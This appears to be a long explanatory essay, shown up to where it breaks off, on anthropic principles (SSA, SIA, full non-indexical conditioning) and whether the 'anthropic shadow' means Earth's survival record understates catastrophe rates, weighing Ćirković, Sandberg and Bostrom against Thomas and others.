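# What can be concluded about catastrophe rates whichever anthropic principle is right

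## The question, the model and four ways of reasoning from one's own existence

Most estimates of how often disasters strike begin with a record of the past. Geologists count craters and ash layers, historians count wars and near misses, and risk assessors divide the count by the length of the record. This method is harder to apply to disasters large enough to end the human species or to have kept it from appearing, because nobody can find such an event in their own past. People would see a long record of survival whether such disasters were rare or common, since only people whose ancestors survived are there to look.

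*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* calls a bias of this kind an "observation selection effect". When a fishing net catches only some of the fish in a lake, the bias comes from the instrument, whereas with extinction it comes from the observer's own existence. The conclusions we can draw about catastrophe rates from a history of survival therefore depend on how we should treat our own existence as evidence, and philosophers and statisticians have not agreed on how to do so. A rule for this is called an anthropic principle. Three such rules compete with one another and with the view that ordinary statistics is enough without a special rule.

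All of these approaches are Bayesian. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, the likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The arithmetic is shorter with odds, because the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. If two hypotheses start at even odds and the evidence is three times as likely under the first, the first ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4.

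### The model

A simple model captures the catastrophe question. Time is divided into periods, and in each period a potentially fatal event strikes a planet with probability P. The planet's observers survive the event with probability Q, in which case it leaves a trace in the record. Otherwise they all die, leaving no one to read the record. After n periods, surviving observers divide the number of traces by n to get an observed frequency f, but they want to know P. Observers survive one period with probability 1 − P + PQ, because either no event occurs or one occurs and they survive it. If P and Q stay constant and the periods are independent, they survive all n periods with probability (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ.

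Take a thousand planets over a single period, with P at 20 per cent and Q at 50 per cent. On average, events strike 200 planets and empty 100 of them. Of the 900 planets that still have observers, 100 carry a trace, so f averages 11 per cent among survivors against a true rate of 20. (With P at 1/2 and Q at 1/10, the shortfall grows to a factor of 5.5.)

An observer on one of the 900 planets can reason from the traces, which understate P among survivors. She also knows that her planet still has observers, which is more likely if P is low. If she counts both facts as evidence, the simplest version of the calculation gives the face-value estimate, that P is close to f, as though the record were an ordinary sample. If she takes survival as given and learns only from the rest of the record, she gets a higher figure, the survival-conditioned estimate. The dispute is over whether survival should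 count as evidence, and the principles behind it are easier to see in a case where nobody dies.

### Four principles, one coin toss

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people exist. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a hundred, in rooms 1 to 100. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see anyone else. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) uses the same example with a thousand people instead of a hundred. An occupant asks herself how probable it is that she is in the small world of ten people, before she reads the number on her door and again after she sees that it is 7.

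Under ordinary conditioning, she updates according to how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and adds no rule about observers. Somebody was certain to exist whichever way the coin fell, and somebody was certain to occupy room 7, so her probability for the small world stays at 1/2 throughout.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated, one reasons as if one were a random draw from the observers in one's reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers one might have been, which here is all the occupants. Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, describes a follower of SSA as starting from a non-anthropic prior and then updating on her position in the world. Under SSA, existing is no evidence about the coin, so the occupant starts with a probability of 1/2 for each world. The chance of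 a 7 on her door is 1/10 after heads and 1/100 after tails, so seeing one shifts the odds to 10 to 1 for the small world and raises its probability to 10/11.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be oneself. Before the occupant reads her door, ten people in the small world could be her and a hundred in the large one, which gives the small world a probability of 1/11. After she reads the 7, only one person in each world could be her, so the probability is 1/2. Dennis Dieks first discussed the idea, Bostrom named it and argued against it, and Olum is among its defenders. Older papers treat SIA as an addition to SSA and write the pair as SSA+SIA, which corresponds to the definition given here.

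The statistician Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) rejects SSA and SIA as ad hoc. Under FNC, the occupant conditions on everything she remembers, but not on the "indexical" fact that the memories are hers. Her evidence is then that someone with exactly these memories exists. Let ε be the tiny chance that any given occupant has them. Before she reads her door, the chance that somebody has them is about 10ε after heads and 100ε after tails, so the probability of the small world is 1/11. Once her memories include the 7, only the occupant of room 7 could have them in either world. The chance that somebody has them is then ε after either heads or tails, so the probability of the small world is 1/2.

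| Principle | Small world, before reading the door | Small world, after reading a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA (all occupants in the class) | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| FNC | 1/11 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, SIA and FNC alike, the 7 multiplies the odds on the small world by ten. The three differ on what odds the occupant should have started with. Neal describes the difference in general terms, using D for the number of people in a world who have exactly one's own evidence and C for the number in the reference class. If two worlds have equal priors, the odds between them are the ratio of their D/C values under SSA. Under SIA they are the ratio of their D values, because weighting each world by C cancels the division by C. The choice of reference class therefore makes no difference under SIA, as long as the class contains everyone who could have had the same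 evidence.

Under SSA, the answer can depend on what counts as something the occupant might have been. In Olum's example, the extra rooms hold chimpanzees if the coin lands tails. If she might have been a chimpanzee, a low number on her door is strong evidence for heads. If not, she was bound to be in one of the first ten rooms, and the number tells her nothing about the coin. She would therefore need a view on the mental capacities of chimpanzees to estimate the probability of heads, even though she already knows she is not a chimpanzee.

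The choice between SSA and SIA depends on what existing resembles. Olum compares two experiments. In the first, the experimenter flips a coin and then randomly draws ten subjects for heads or a thousand for tails from a very large pool. Anyone chosen has good reason to suspect tails, and learning that her room number is low brings her back to even odds. In the second, the experimenter guarantees one particular person a place whatever the coin shows, so a low number is evidence for heads for that person. Olum holds that creation is like the random draw because everyone in the coin-toss story can reason the same way, whereas the guarantee singles one person out. The philosopher John Leslie objected that this treats people as if they had once been souls waiting for a body.

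Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, attributes the same split to the difference between being in a set of worlds and picking from a set of worlds. A prisoner who knows that her prison has one block of two cells and one of six, and finds that she is in cell 2, should give each block a probability of 1/2. But if someone picks at random between an urn of two numbered balls and an urn of six, and then draws ball 2, they should give the small urn a probability of 3/4. Garisto concludes that any effect of this kind depends on how one assumes the selection works.

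One of Olum's arguments bears directly on extinction. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people on tails and N people on heads. Under SSA, an occupant who has not yet read her door assigns heads a probability of 1/2 for every N down to 1, but zero when N is 0, because she would not exist if the coin had landed heads. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly to zero as N shrinks. A fatal catastrophe leaves no observers, so the catastrophe model repeatedly involves the N = 0 case, where the SSA probability jumps.

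### What each principle costs

The best-known problem with SSA is that it leads to the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and Leslie introduced and which Gott and Nielsen reached independently in other forms. The argument works like the coin toss, with humanity in place of the rooms. Olum supposes that about 60 billion humans have lived so far and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If the reference class is all humans, a birth rank near 60 billion is a thousand times as likely with the smaller total. Someone who gave early extinction a probability of 1 per cent before considering her birth rank must then raise it to 91 per cent, although she has learned nothing about asteroids or weapons. Gott's version instead treats the present as a random moment in the life of the species, which gives a 95 per cent chance that it falls outside the first and last 2.5 per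 cent of that life. Given a past of 200,000 years, there is then a 95 per cent chance that the species will last between another 5,100 years and another 7.8 million years.

Neal thinks the argument is absurd, mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class, and he shows that the same reasoning applies to other questions. Suppose there will only ever be a trillion humans, and that any intelligent beings on Jupiter would number ten thousand trillion. Under SSA with all intelligent observers in the reference class, being human reduces the odds that the Jupiter beings exist by a factor of ten thousand.

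Bostrom does not accept the doomsday conclusion either. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he replaces whole observers with "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's life, and allows different moments to have different reference classes. An occupant who has read her door may then class herself only with those who have also read a 7. Everyone in that class has the same evidence under heads and under tails, so the probability of the small world returns to 1/2. The 10/11 in the table therefore depends on using SSA with a particular reference class, and a defender of SSA can reject it.

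SIA defeats the doomsday argument because the long future contains a thousand times as many people whom one could have been, which cancels the factor of a thousand from the birth rank. But SIA also leads to Bostrom's counterexample, the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, one with about ten intelligent species in the universe and the other with about ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA holds the second to be a trillion times as probable without any further evidence. She will keep to it against almost any experiment, since the chance that the experiment was done wrong is far greater than one in a trillion. Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, concludes that anyone who wants to escape the doomsday argument must find another way.

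Neal replies that it matters why the theories differ. He takes a theory of Marochnik's on which Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, say a tenth of it. A follower of SIA gives the theory odds of 1 to 10, because it allows fewer observers. Suppose astronomers then find the Sun inside the zone. This was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a chance of 1/10 on the rival view, so the odds return to even. A follower of SSA who had not known the Sun's position moves from even odds to 10 to 1 in the theory's favour. Neal finds the SIA answer reasonable here, where the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ in how densely observers populate it. This answers the charge that SIA is absurd in general, but where cosmological theories differ in the size of the universe, Neal thinks the thought experiment supports no clear verdict.

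FNC gives the same answers as SIA when the universe is of moderate size, so it shares that difficulty. Its own best-known problem arises in a universe large enough to contain duplicates of everyone. Somebody with one's memories then exists under every hypothesis, so FNC can no longer distinguish between hypotheses. Tomasik also notes this weakness in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. *Anthropics* adds that FNC is inconsistent over time, because the probability one expects to assign later can differ from the one assigned now. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose full indexical conditioning, which adds a sampling step like that of SSA.

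Ordinary conditioning seems the simplest option, and *Antropocentric Bias* defends it, arguing that anthropic methods fail to connect with the selection effects that statisticians already handle. But its result depends on what one takes the evidence to be. In an example from Neal, an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely, and each subject flips a coin three times. One of them records heads, tails, tails. If she conditions on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, the probability that there are twenty subjects rises from 5 per cent to 6.9 per cent. If she conditions on the fact that she was recruited and recorded it, or on the existence of a subject with all her particular memories, it rises to 9.5 per cent. The catastrophe model has the same ambiguity. If there are enough planets, it is nearly certain for any P below 1 that somebody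 somewhere survived, so that fact is little evidence about P, whereas the survival of the observers on this planet is evidence for a low P.

### What it can mean to hold under every principle

Each of the four rules faces a known objection, so a conclusion that does not depend on which rule is chosen is worth more than one that does. A conclusion can be independent of the choice in three senses, and the coin toss gives an example of each.

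The strongest kind of agreement is when the principles give the same number. If the door had read 57, the small world would have had probability zero under every principle. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) makes a claim of this kind about catastrophe rates. Averaging over the ways observers might be scattered through space, Simpson estimates a global catastrophic risk of about 0.2 per cent a year under both SSA and SIA, or roughly 18 per cent over a century. However, the agreement covers only those two principles and depends on the averaging.

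A weaker sense requires only the same direction of change. Reading a 7 raises the probability of the small world under SSA, SIA and FNC and leaves it unchanged under ordinary conditioning, so it doesn't count against the small world on any principle. Claims about direction need a stated baseline, because two people can both be right about the arithmetic and still disagree about whether anthropic reasoning has made the small world more likely. Under SIA, the 7 raises the probability of the small world from 1/11 to 1/2, which is a large rise from the occupant's probability just before reading it but no rise from the 1/2 given by the fair coin.

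In the remaining sense, every principle gives the same bound. After the 7, the small world has a probability of at least 1/2 whichever principle is right, and it may be as high as 10/11. A bound is often enough for a risk assessor, since many decisions depend only on whether a risk exceeds some threshold.

Bostrom proposed a related test for arguments inside SSA. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, he suggests that an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable to the extent that its conclusion survives changes in the reference class. He writes that "such robustness is one hallmark of scientific objectivity." But the class may not be so narrow that it contains only observers with exactly one's own evidence. *Observation Selection Theory* shows why with a simple case. One theory puts two black-bearded men and one white-bearded man in three rooms, and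 a rival theory puts one black-bearded man and two white-bearded men there. A man who finds that his own beard is black should favour the first theory by 2 to 1. If his reference class contains only black-bearded men, however, the colour of his beard gives him no evidence for either theory.

Within such limits, almost any reference class supports the conclusion that one is not a freak observer, a brain that condensed by chance out of a gas cloud. The explanation of why drivers so often find themselves in the slow lane, which is that more drivers are in it, is nearly as firm. The doomsday argument is much weaker, because it works only for someone who puts herself in the same reference class as beings of the far future. Their concerns and even their physical makeup may be quite unlike hers, and Bostrom sees no rational obligation to include them.

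He also noticed that the paradoxes seem to arise only when the hypotheses being compared differ in how many observers exist. Hypotheses about catastrophe rates differ in this way, because across many planets a higher P leaves fewer of them with anyone to keep a record.

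## The view that the record understates the danger on any principle

In the catastrophe model, surviving observers have a record that understates P on average. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect and took it as a reason to distrust estimates of extinction risk based on Earth's own history. Their argument would be convenient for risk assessors, because it seems to work whichever of SSA, SIA and FNC is right. On this view, only survivors can read a record, so anyone who estimates a rate from that record should correct it upwards.

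### The 5.5-fold example

Ćirković and colleagues start with a single period of a million years and an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra. Toba's eruption 74,000 years ago may have reduced the human population to about a thousand people. In their example, such an eruption has an even chance of happening within the period, so P is 1/2, and humans have one chance in ten of surviving it, so Q is 1/10. Observers reach the end of the period without an eruption with probability 1 − P = 0.5, and after one with probability PQ = 0.05. The chance that a surviving observer has an eruption in her past is therefore

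PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The true chance of 1/2 is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and in general it equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q. The ratio is larger for rarer events, approaching 1/Q as P shrinks, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

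The 1/11 is an average over survivors, and it doesn't yet tell any one of them what to believe about P. Suppose an observer has a record of n periods and takes her survival as given. Each period then shows a trace with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If she sets this equal to the frequency f in her record and solves for P, she gets

P = f / (Q + f(1 − Q)).

This is the survival-conditioned estimate. It gives the true value of 1/2 when f is 1/11 and Q is 1/10. For rare events it is close to f/Q, so with the same Q, a record with one trace in every thousand periods gives a P of about one in a hundred.

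The formula also makes the claim about certain extinction precise. If observers always survive the event, the chance of a 100-period record with no traces is less than one in twenty when P is above 3 per cent. By the same standard, such a record rules out only values of P above 23 per cent if observers survive one time in ten, and only values above 75 per cent if they survive one time in a hundred. If they never survive, every living observer has an empty record whatever P is, so the record cannot rule out any value of P.

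The 2010 paper also contains a more general model, with several possible disasters in a row, in which the correction disappears. Ćirković and colleagues calculate the joint probability that an observer exists and sees a given number of disasters, starting with every disaster rate and every lethality equally likely. An observer who sees two disasters in four slots then gets an average estimate of 1/2 for the rate. She would get the same answer for the bias of a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses, where survival plays no part. Using the joint probability means counting her survival as evidence, which cancels the upward correction. The case for the shadow must therefore depend on the single-period example and on a reason for taking survival as given.

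### Which hazards the correction would affect

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its rate is uncertain enough, and if estimates of the rate come largely from traces on Earth. The hazards they list are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares.

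Their main example is asteroid impacts. Their plot of known craters by size and age has a gap where large, recent craters would be, and the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater is the one clear outlier. They warn against reading the gap as proof that large impacts are rare, because nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years. But the gap is not much evidence for a shadow, since it would also appear if large impacts were rare and few or none happened in such a short time.

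The example of the craters also shows that a constant Q is a simplification, because a catastrophe may rule out observers only for a while. The Chicxulub impact probably left the planet unfit to produce intelligent observers two million years later, but it did not prevent them from appearing 65 million years later. The shadow therefore depends on both how severe an event was and how long ago it happened. The more recent a severe event would have been, the less likely observers are to find it in their own past.

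Evidence from outside Earth's history reduces the problem. Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids directly, and Ćirković and colleagues grant that these searches now matter more than counting craters. Astronomers estimate supernova rates partly from other galaxies, and the risk from a passing black hole from what they know about nearby stars, so neither estimate depends much on Earth having survived. The Moon's craters erode far more slowly than Earth's, but they are of limited use because scientists cannot yet date a large set of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual episode about four billion years ago.

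The argument applies most strongly to claims of safety that rest on survival alone. Some physicists have asked whether a particle collider could trigger a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy the Earth and spread outwards. Hut and Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at energies well above those of any collider then in prospect, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that Q is zero for such an event, so observers would find their planet intact however often the event happened elsewhere. They find the same mistake in the 2008 safety report on the Large Hadron Collider. They accept another part of Hut and Rees's argument, that nature produces far more of these collisions than any conceivable accelerator. That comparison limits how much an accelerator could add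 to the natural risk, but it doesn't show that the natural risk is small. To show that, they use a bound by Tegmark and Bostrom, which is based on the Earth's late formation date instead of its survival.

### Why the choice of principle might not matter

One might expect the correction to hold on any principle. Under both SSA and SIA, every observer with a record whom one could be is a survivor. Under FNC, nobody has memories of an extinction to condition on, and anyone who uses ordinary conditioning is alive to do so. So for any given value of P, survivors will on average see too few events, whichever principle is right.

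In *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), a discussion on the website Less Wrong, one contributor wrote that people can accept the shadow argument whatever type of anthropic reasoning they use, but gave no derivation. This is surprising because the same contributor called SIA the only consistent anthropic principle, and SIA gives extra weight to worlds with more survivors, which are the safer ones. The observation about averages holds on every principle, but it describes the record to expect for a given P, and a risk assessor has to estimate P from the record.

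Another contributor to the thread, RHollerith, stated the missing step explicitly while discussing self-improving AI. He argued that if you could not survive an event, its absence over the past fifty years is no evidence against it, and your probability for it should be what it was at the start. PeterS asked him to imagine a revolver that holds either one bullet or none, and whether someone who has pulled the trigger several times and lived still has no idea if it is loaded.

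RHollerith at first said yes, provided that the player spins the cylinder before each pull. He relied on the rule that if one result of a test would lower a probability, the other must raise it. He reasoned that a shot could not raise the player's probability that the gun is loaded, because she would be dead, so a click could not lower it. But the rule applies to probabilities that she can work out before she pulls the trigger. She knows then that a shot would mean the gun is loaded, and that a click is more likely if it is empty. If she starts at even odds and the gun has six chambers, ten clicks lower the probability of a bullet to 14 per cent.

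A third contributor asked whether RHollerith would still bet at even odds after a million clicks. RHollerith replied that his analysis of the revolver was probably wrong. He kept the weaker claim that selection effects reduce what one can learn from survival, and he suggested that the revolver differs from AI because the player knows how a revolver works. But in both cases survival is more likely if the risk is lower, and not knowing the mechanism only makes it harder to say how much more likely.

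### The bird's eye and the worm's eye

Jonas Moss stated the case for the shadow in more careful statistical terms in the comments on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay that disputes it. Moss distinguished two likelihoods. The bird's-eye likelihood is the probability, given P, that a planet's observers survive and have a particular record. The worm's-eye likelihood is the probability of that record given P and given that they survived. It equals the bird's-eye likelihood divided by the probability of surviving all n periods, (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ.

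The choice between the bird's-eye and worm's-eye likelihoods can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that observers survive an event one time in ten, that their record covers ten periods and shows one event, and that P, the probability of an event in each period, is either 1/10 or 1/2. The record then favours the lower rate by about 40 to 1 on the bird's-eye likelihood, but the higher rate by almost 4 to 1 on the worm's-eye likelihood.

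Moss first argued for the worm's eye by saying that people can only find themselves in worlds where they exist, so they should restrict their probabilities to those worlds. He compared this to the situation of a person outside the universe who is promised a look at a world, and whose guide discards every world in which observers have died. She will see a surviving world whatever P is, so she learns nothing about P from seeing one, and the worm's-eye likelihood is clearly the right one for her. The comparison depends on the promise, because if her guide had picked one world at random and might have had nothing to show her, seeing a living world would be evidence that worlds are fairly safe. Moss conceded that no one is promised existence, but he doubted that this mattered, because no one is left to estimate P in a world whose observers have died.

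A version of Russian roulette in the essay changed his mind. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and a gun that fires once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. If her survival is no evidence of which gun she has, she has no reason to prefer keeping it to switching. But a player who always keeps her gun survives both rounds about half the time, because she only needs to have picked the safe gun at the start. A player who always switches survives both about one time in a thousand, because she has to fire the dangerous gun once.

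Moss agreed that the worm's-eye player was incoherent, because she treats her survival as certain when she learns about the guns and as uncertain when she chooses between them. He moved back towards the bird's-eye view and marked his original comment as no longer endorsed, though he remained uneasy about "pretending we could have observed non-existence". The example shows that someone who uses the worm's-eye probability to make decisions can expect to do badly, and a risk assessor needs a probability for making decisions. It does not prove that the bird's-eye probability is correct, and the essay doesn't claim that it does.

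### Turchin's baseline

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, written with two anonymous co-authors, Turchin (2022) replies to three objections to the anthropic shadow. One appeals to the Gaia hypothesis that feedbacks keep the climate stable, which would mean the Earth needed less luck to stay habitable for so long. Turchin answers that a new kind of event, such as a very fast rise in carbon dioxide, could overwhelm those feedbacks. That is possible, but it is a reason to be careful about conditions that the record doesn't cover, and it would apply even if the record had no selection effects.

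Another objection is that people living long ago were observers too. If extinction were frequent, most human observers would live early in their species' history, so our late position suggests that the rate is low. Turchin replies that qualified observers appeared only about fifty years ago. This choice of a narrow reference class can matter under SSA, but it is irrelevant under SIA or FNC, so it cannot support a correction meant to hold on every principle.

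The objection from SIA is the most serious because, if it holds, no correction remains. In Turchin's example, a catastrophe sterilises Earth-like planets at random, with a half-life of 100 million years in one universe and 200 million years in another. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, about one planet in 35 trillion would survive in the first universe and one in 5.9 million in the second. The second, safer universe would then have about 5.9 million times as many living planets (the paper gives 500 million, but its formula, 2 to the power 22.5, gives 5.9 million). Under SIA, observers should therefore expect to be in the safer universe.

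Turchin grants this, but says that even the safer universe is dangerous. Its inhabitants have been extremely lucky and have no trace of the hazard in their past. He calls the remaining effect a baseline shadow, common to all habitable planets, and compares it to the rate of difficult evolutionary steps such as the origin of life. He thinks SIA can rule out a shadow stronger than the baseline, but not the baseline itself.

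The baseline holds in this example only because the example contains no safer universe. Suppose we add one with a half-life of 4.5 billion years, in which half of the planets survive to the Earth's present age. It would have about three million times as many living planets as the universe with the 200-million-year half-life, and SIA would shift the odds in its favour by that factor. The two universes would end up with equal odds only if the dangerous one had been three million times as probable before taking survival into account. The same holds for planets within a single universe, where the dangerous kind would have to outnumber the safe kind by three million to one at the start.

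Physics or geology might justify a dangerous baseline. Turchin cites Tyrrell's computer simulations of the histories of many Earth-like planets, in which chance played a significant part in whether a planet stayed habitable. Such results are direct evidence about the hazard, and if they were strong enough they would support a dangerous baseline on any principle. But someone who had them would already know that the hazard was high and would not need to correct an estimate drawn from the record. The origin of life is a similar case. Chemistry might show that life hardly ever starts. The fact that life started here would not refute that, but it would not be a reason to believe it either. Under SIA, then, a common hazard can be severe, but a surviving observer has no general reason to estimate it as higher than her record shows.

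This also limits what Turchin infers from the shadow. His main concern is that a long-overdue catastrophe may need only a small push, like a pin touching an overfilled balloon. He is not much concerned about a shorter natural future for the Earth, since in most plausible cases it would still last for millions of years. He applies the idea of a small push to the climate, citing a simulation in which a water-covered planet has a second semi-stable state with a mean temperature of 57°C, against about 15°C on Earth today. If such a tipping point exists, climate scientists have good reason to look for it. But our survival is evidence that the point is close only if we already have grounds to think the Earth has been lucky.

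### The premise the view needs

Most of the case for the shadow follows from the arithmetic of the model. But that arithmetic supports a higher estimate of P on every principle only if survival itself carries no information about P. In the ten-period example, observers are about 154 times as likely to survive if P is 1/10 as if P is 1/2. The worm's-eye calculation favours the higher rate only because it leaves this factor out.

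## The view that the record can be taken at face value

If survival counts as evidence along with the rest of the record, the upward correction disappears. Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this holds in general, and that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He agrees that someone who takes survival as given should estimate a rate higher than the observed frequency. But long survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the best estimate from the whole record is close to the observed frequency.

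### How the two effects cancel

Thomas's example is a man called Jack, who belongs to the nth generation on a planet with supervolcanoes. Jack knows Q and wants to estimate P. His record covers n periods and shows k eruptions, so f is k/n. For a given P, exactly k eruptions strike with probability C(n, k) Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The chance that life survives all k of them is Qᵏ. The likelihood of everything Jack knows is therefore

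C(n, k) Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The last factor, Qᵏ, does not contain P, because the rate affects survival only through the number of eruptions, which Jack has already counted. It therefore multiplies the likelihood of every value of P by the same amount and drops out when he compares them. The remaining likelihood is the same as for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses, and it is highest when P equals f.

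As with a coin, a longer record gives stronger evidence. If 8 of 20 tosses land heads, that result is only about 1.5 times as likely for a coin with a 40 per cent chance of heads as for a fair one. If 160 of 400 land heads, it is about 3,000 times as likely. With a short record, the prior still matters a great deal, so Thomas claims only that Jack should become confident that P is close to f if n is large enough and his prior does not rule out the relevant values.

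The survival-conditioned estimate uses only the worm's-eye part of this likelihood and leaves out the chance of surviving all n periods. Suppose Q is 1/10 and Jack finds two traces in 22 periods, so f is 1/11. Given survival, the two traces favour a P of 1/2 over a P of 1/11 by about 15 to 1. But survival favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 79,000 to 1, so the whole record favours 1/11 by about 5,200 to 1. A longer record with the same frequency of traces favours 1/11 even more strongly. Over 110 periods, the traces favour 1/2 by about 840,000 to 1, while survival favours 1/11 by about three trillion trillion to 1.

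Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect and compares it to misreading a medical test. Suppose a test is negative for everyone without a disease and for one in a hundred people who have it. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who was 99.9 per cent likely to have the disease before the test is still about 91 per cent likely to have it afterwards. In Jack's case, survival sets the base rate, and the traces then shift it. Thomas finds the same omission in two published estimates of natural catastrophe rates.

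Thomas disagrees most sharply with Ćirković and colleagues about events that nobody survives. If Q is zero, Jack learns nothing by looking at his record, because he already knows it is empty. But he also knows that life on his planet has lasted n periods, which has a probability of (1 − P)ⁿ. For a thousand periods, that probability is less than one in twenty if P is above 0.3 per cent. Thomas compares Jack to someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times in a row. That person has good evidence that the chance of heads is small, although zero is probably an underestimate, since no chance can be lower.

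By the same reasoning, if survival counts as evidence, an empty record of 100 periods rules out values of P above 3 per cent for every value of Q, not only when observers always survive.

### What the 5.5-fold figure means

The figure of 5.5 from Ćirković and colleagues correctly describes how far the record should fall short if Jack already knows P. But a risk assessor knows f and wants to know P. Once she has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives her no reason to think P is higher than f.

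The two statements are compatible because survivors with a given record come mostly from the safer planets. If a million planets had a P of 1/2 and a million had a P of 1/11, all with a Q of 1/10, about two of the dangerous planets and 153,000 of the safer ones would still have observers after 22 periods. Records on the dangerous planets would understate P by a factor of 5.5 on average. But about 2,800 of the safer planets would have exactly two traces, compared with an expected 0.5 of the dangerous ones. An observer who found two traces and multiplied her frequency by 5.5 would therefore almost always be wrong.

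### When selection does mislead

The analogy of a fishing net makes the anthropic shadow look obvious. In Thomas's version, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, and she learns little from her catch about the smaller fish in the pond because she could not have caught any. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, so it seems that he should learn equally little from his record about fatal eruptions.

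Thomas replies that Sarah's catch is uninformative for a different reason, which is that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. If Sarah knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the large holes would be strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

His other example is survivorship bias. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

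In Jack's case, the existence of an nth generation on his planet corresponds to the holes or the centenarians' age. An nth generation is more likely if P is low, so his situation seems closer to the specially designed net and the random cohort. But Thomas does not base his argument on this resemblance, because Jack differs from David in both versions. David would have been there to do the study no matter who had died.

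### From a coin to a volcano

To find out whether that difference matters, Thomas builds a series of cases that runs from an ordinary coin to Jack's volcano. In the first, Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. Everyone agrees that he should then be confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observed.

Jacob's dog Gemma then joins him. Each time she sees heads, she barks with probability 1 − Q, and she never barks during this run of tosses. Silent runs contain fewer heads than average, but Jacob has counted the heads, and given that number, the chance of silence does not depend on the coin's bias. He can therefore ignore her silence when estimating the bias. The case shows that an estimate does not need correcting merely because it comes from a group of histories that understate the rate on average.

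Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* made this point earlier by imagining a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky belong to a group whose records understate the rate, and if every catastrophe changed the colour, they could be sure of having none in their past. They should still take their records at face value when estimating the rate, because a blue sky is more likely if catastrophes are rare, and this exactly offsets the bias in the records. The mathematics is the same in the extinction model, so any argument for correcting the estimate there has to rely on the fact that the observers would have died.

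In the next case, Jill belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the eruptions on Earth. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth and could have discovered a fatal eruption. Unlike in the barking dog case, eruptions affect how many people ever live. If Jill should reason as Jacob does, the number of observers doesn't affect the inference either.

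The last step returns to Jack, whose existence depended on there being no fatal eruption. Thomas supposes that Jack and Jill know the same history of both planets, and that each knows they are either Jack or Jill. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill does not is that he is Jack. This could affect his estimate of P only if, given what they both know, being Jack were more likely at some values of P than at others. But given that shared knowledge, he could be either Jack or Jill whatever the value of P, and Thomas sees no reason for the odds to depend on P.

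Someone might object that Jack can be certain, without investigating, that there was no fatal eruption, whereas Jill has to find out. Thomas answers that Jack also relies on evidence, which is that Earth has an nth generation. Without evidence, he could not have ruled out being Jill.

The step from Jill to Jack holds even under SSA if Jill and Jack use the same reference class and that class treats them alike. So the principles can give different answers only at the step from the dog to Mars, where the number of people starts to depend on the outcome.

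### Matching credence to chance

Thomas's argument for that step depends on a premise about credence, or degree of belief. If Jacob knows the chance of heads, his credence in heads before he sees a toss should equal that chance. Thomas thinks the same is true of Jill and the eruptions.

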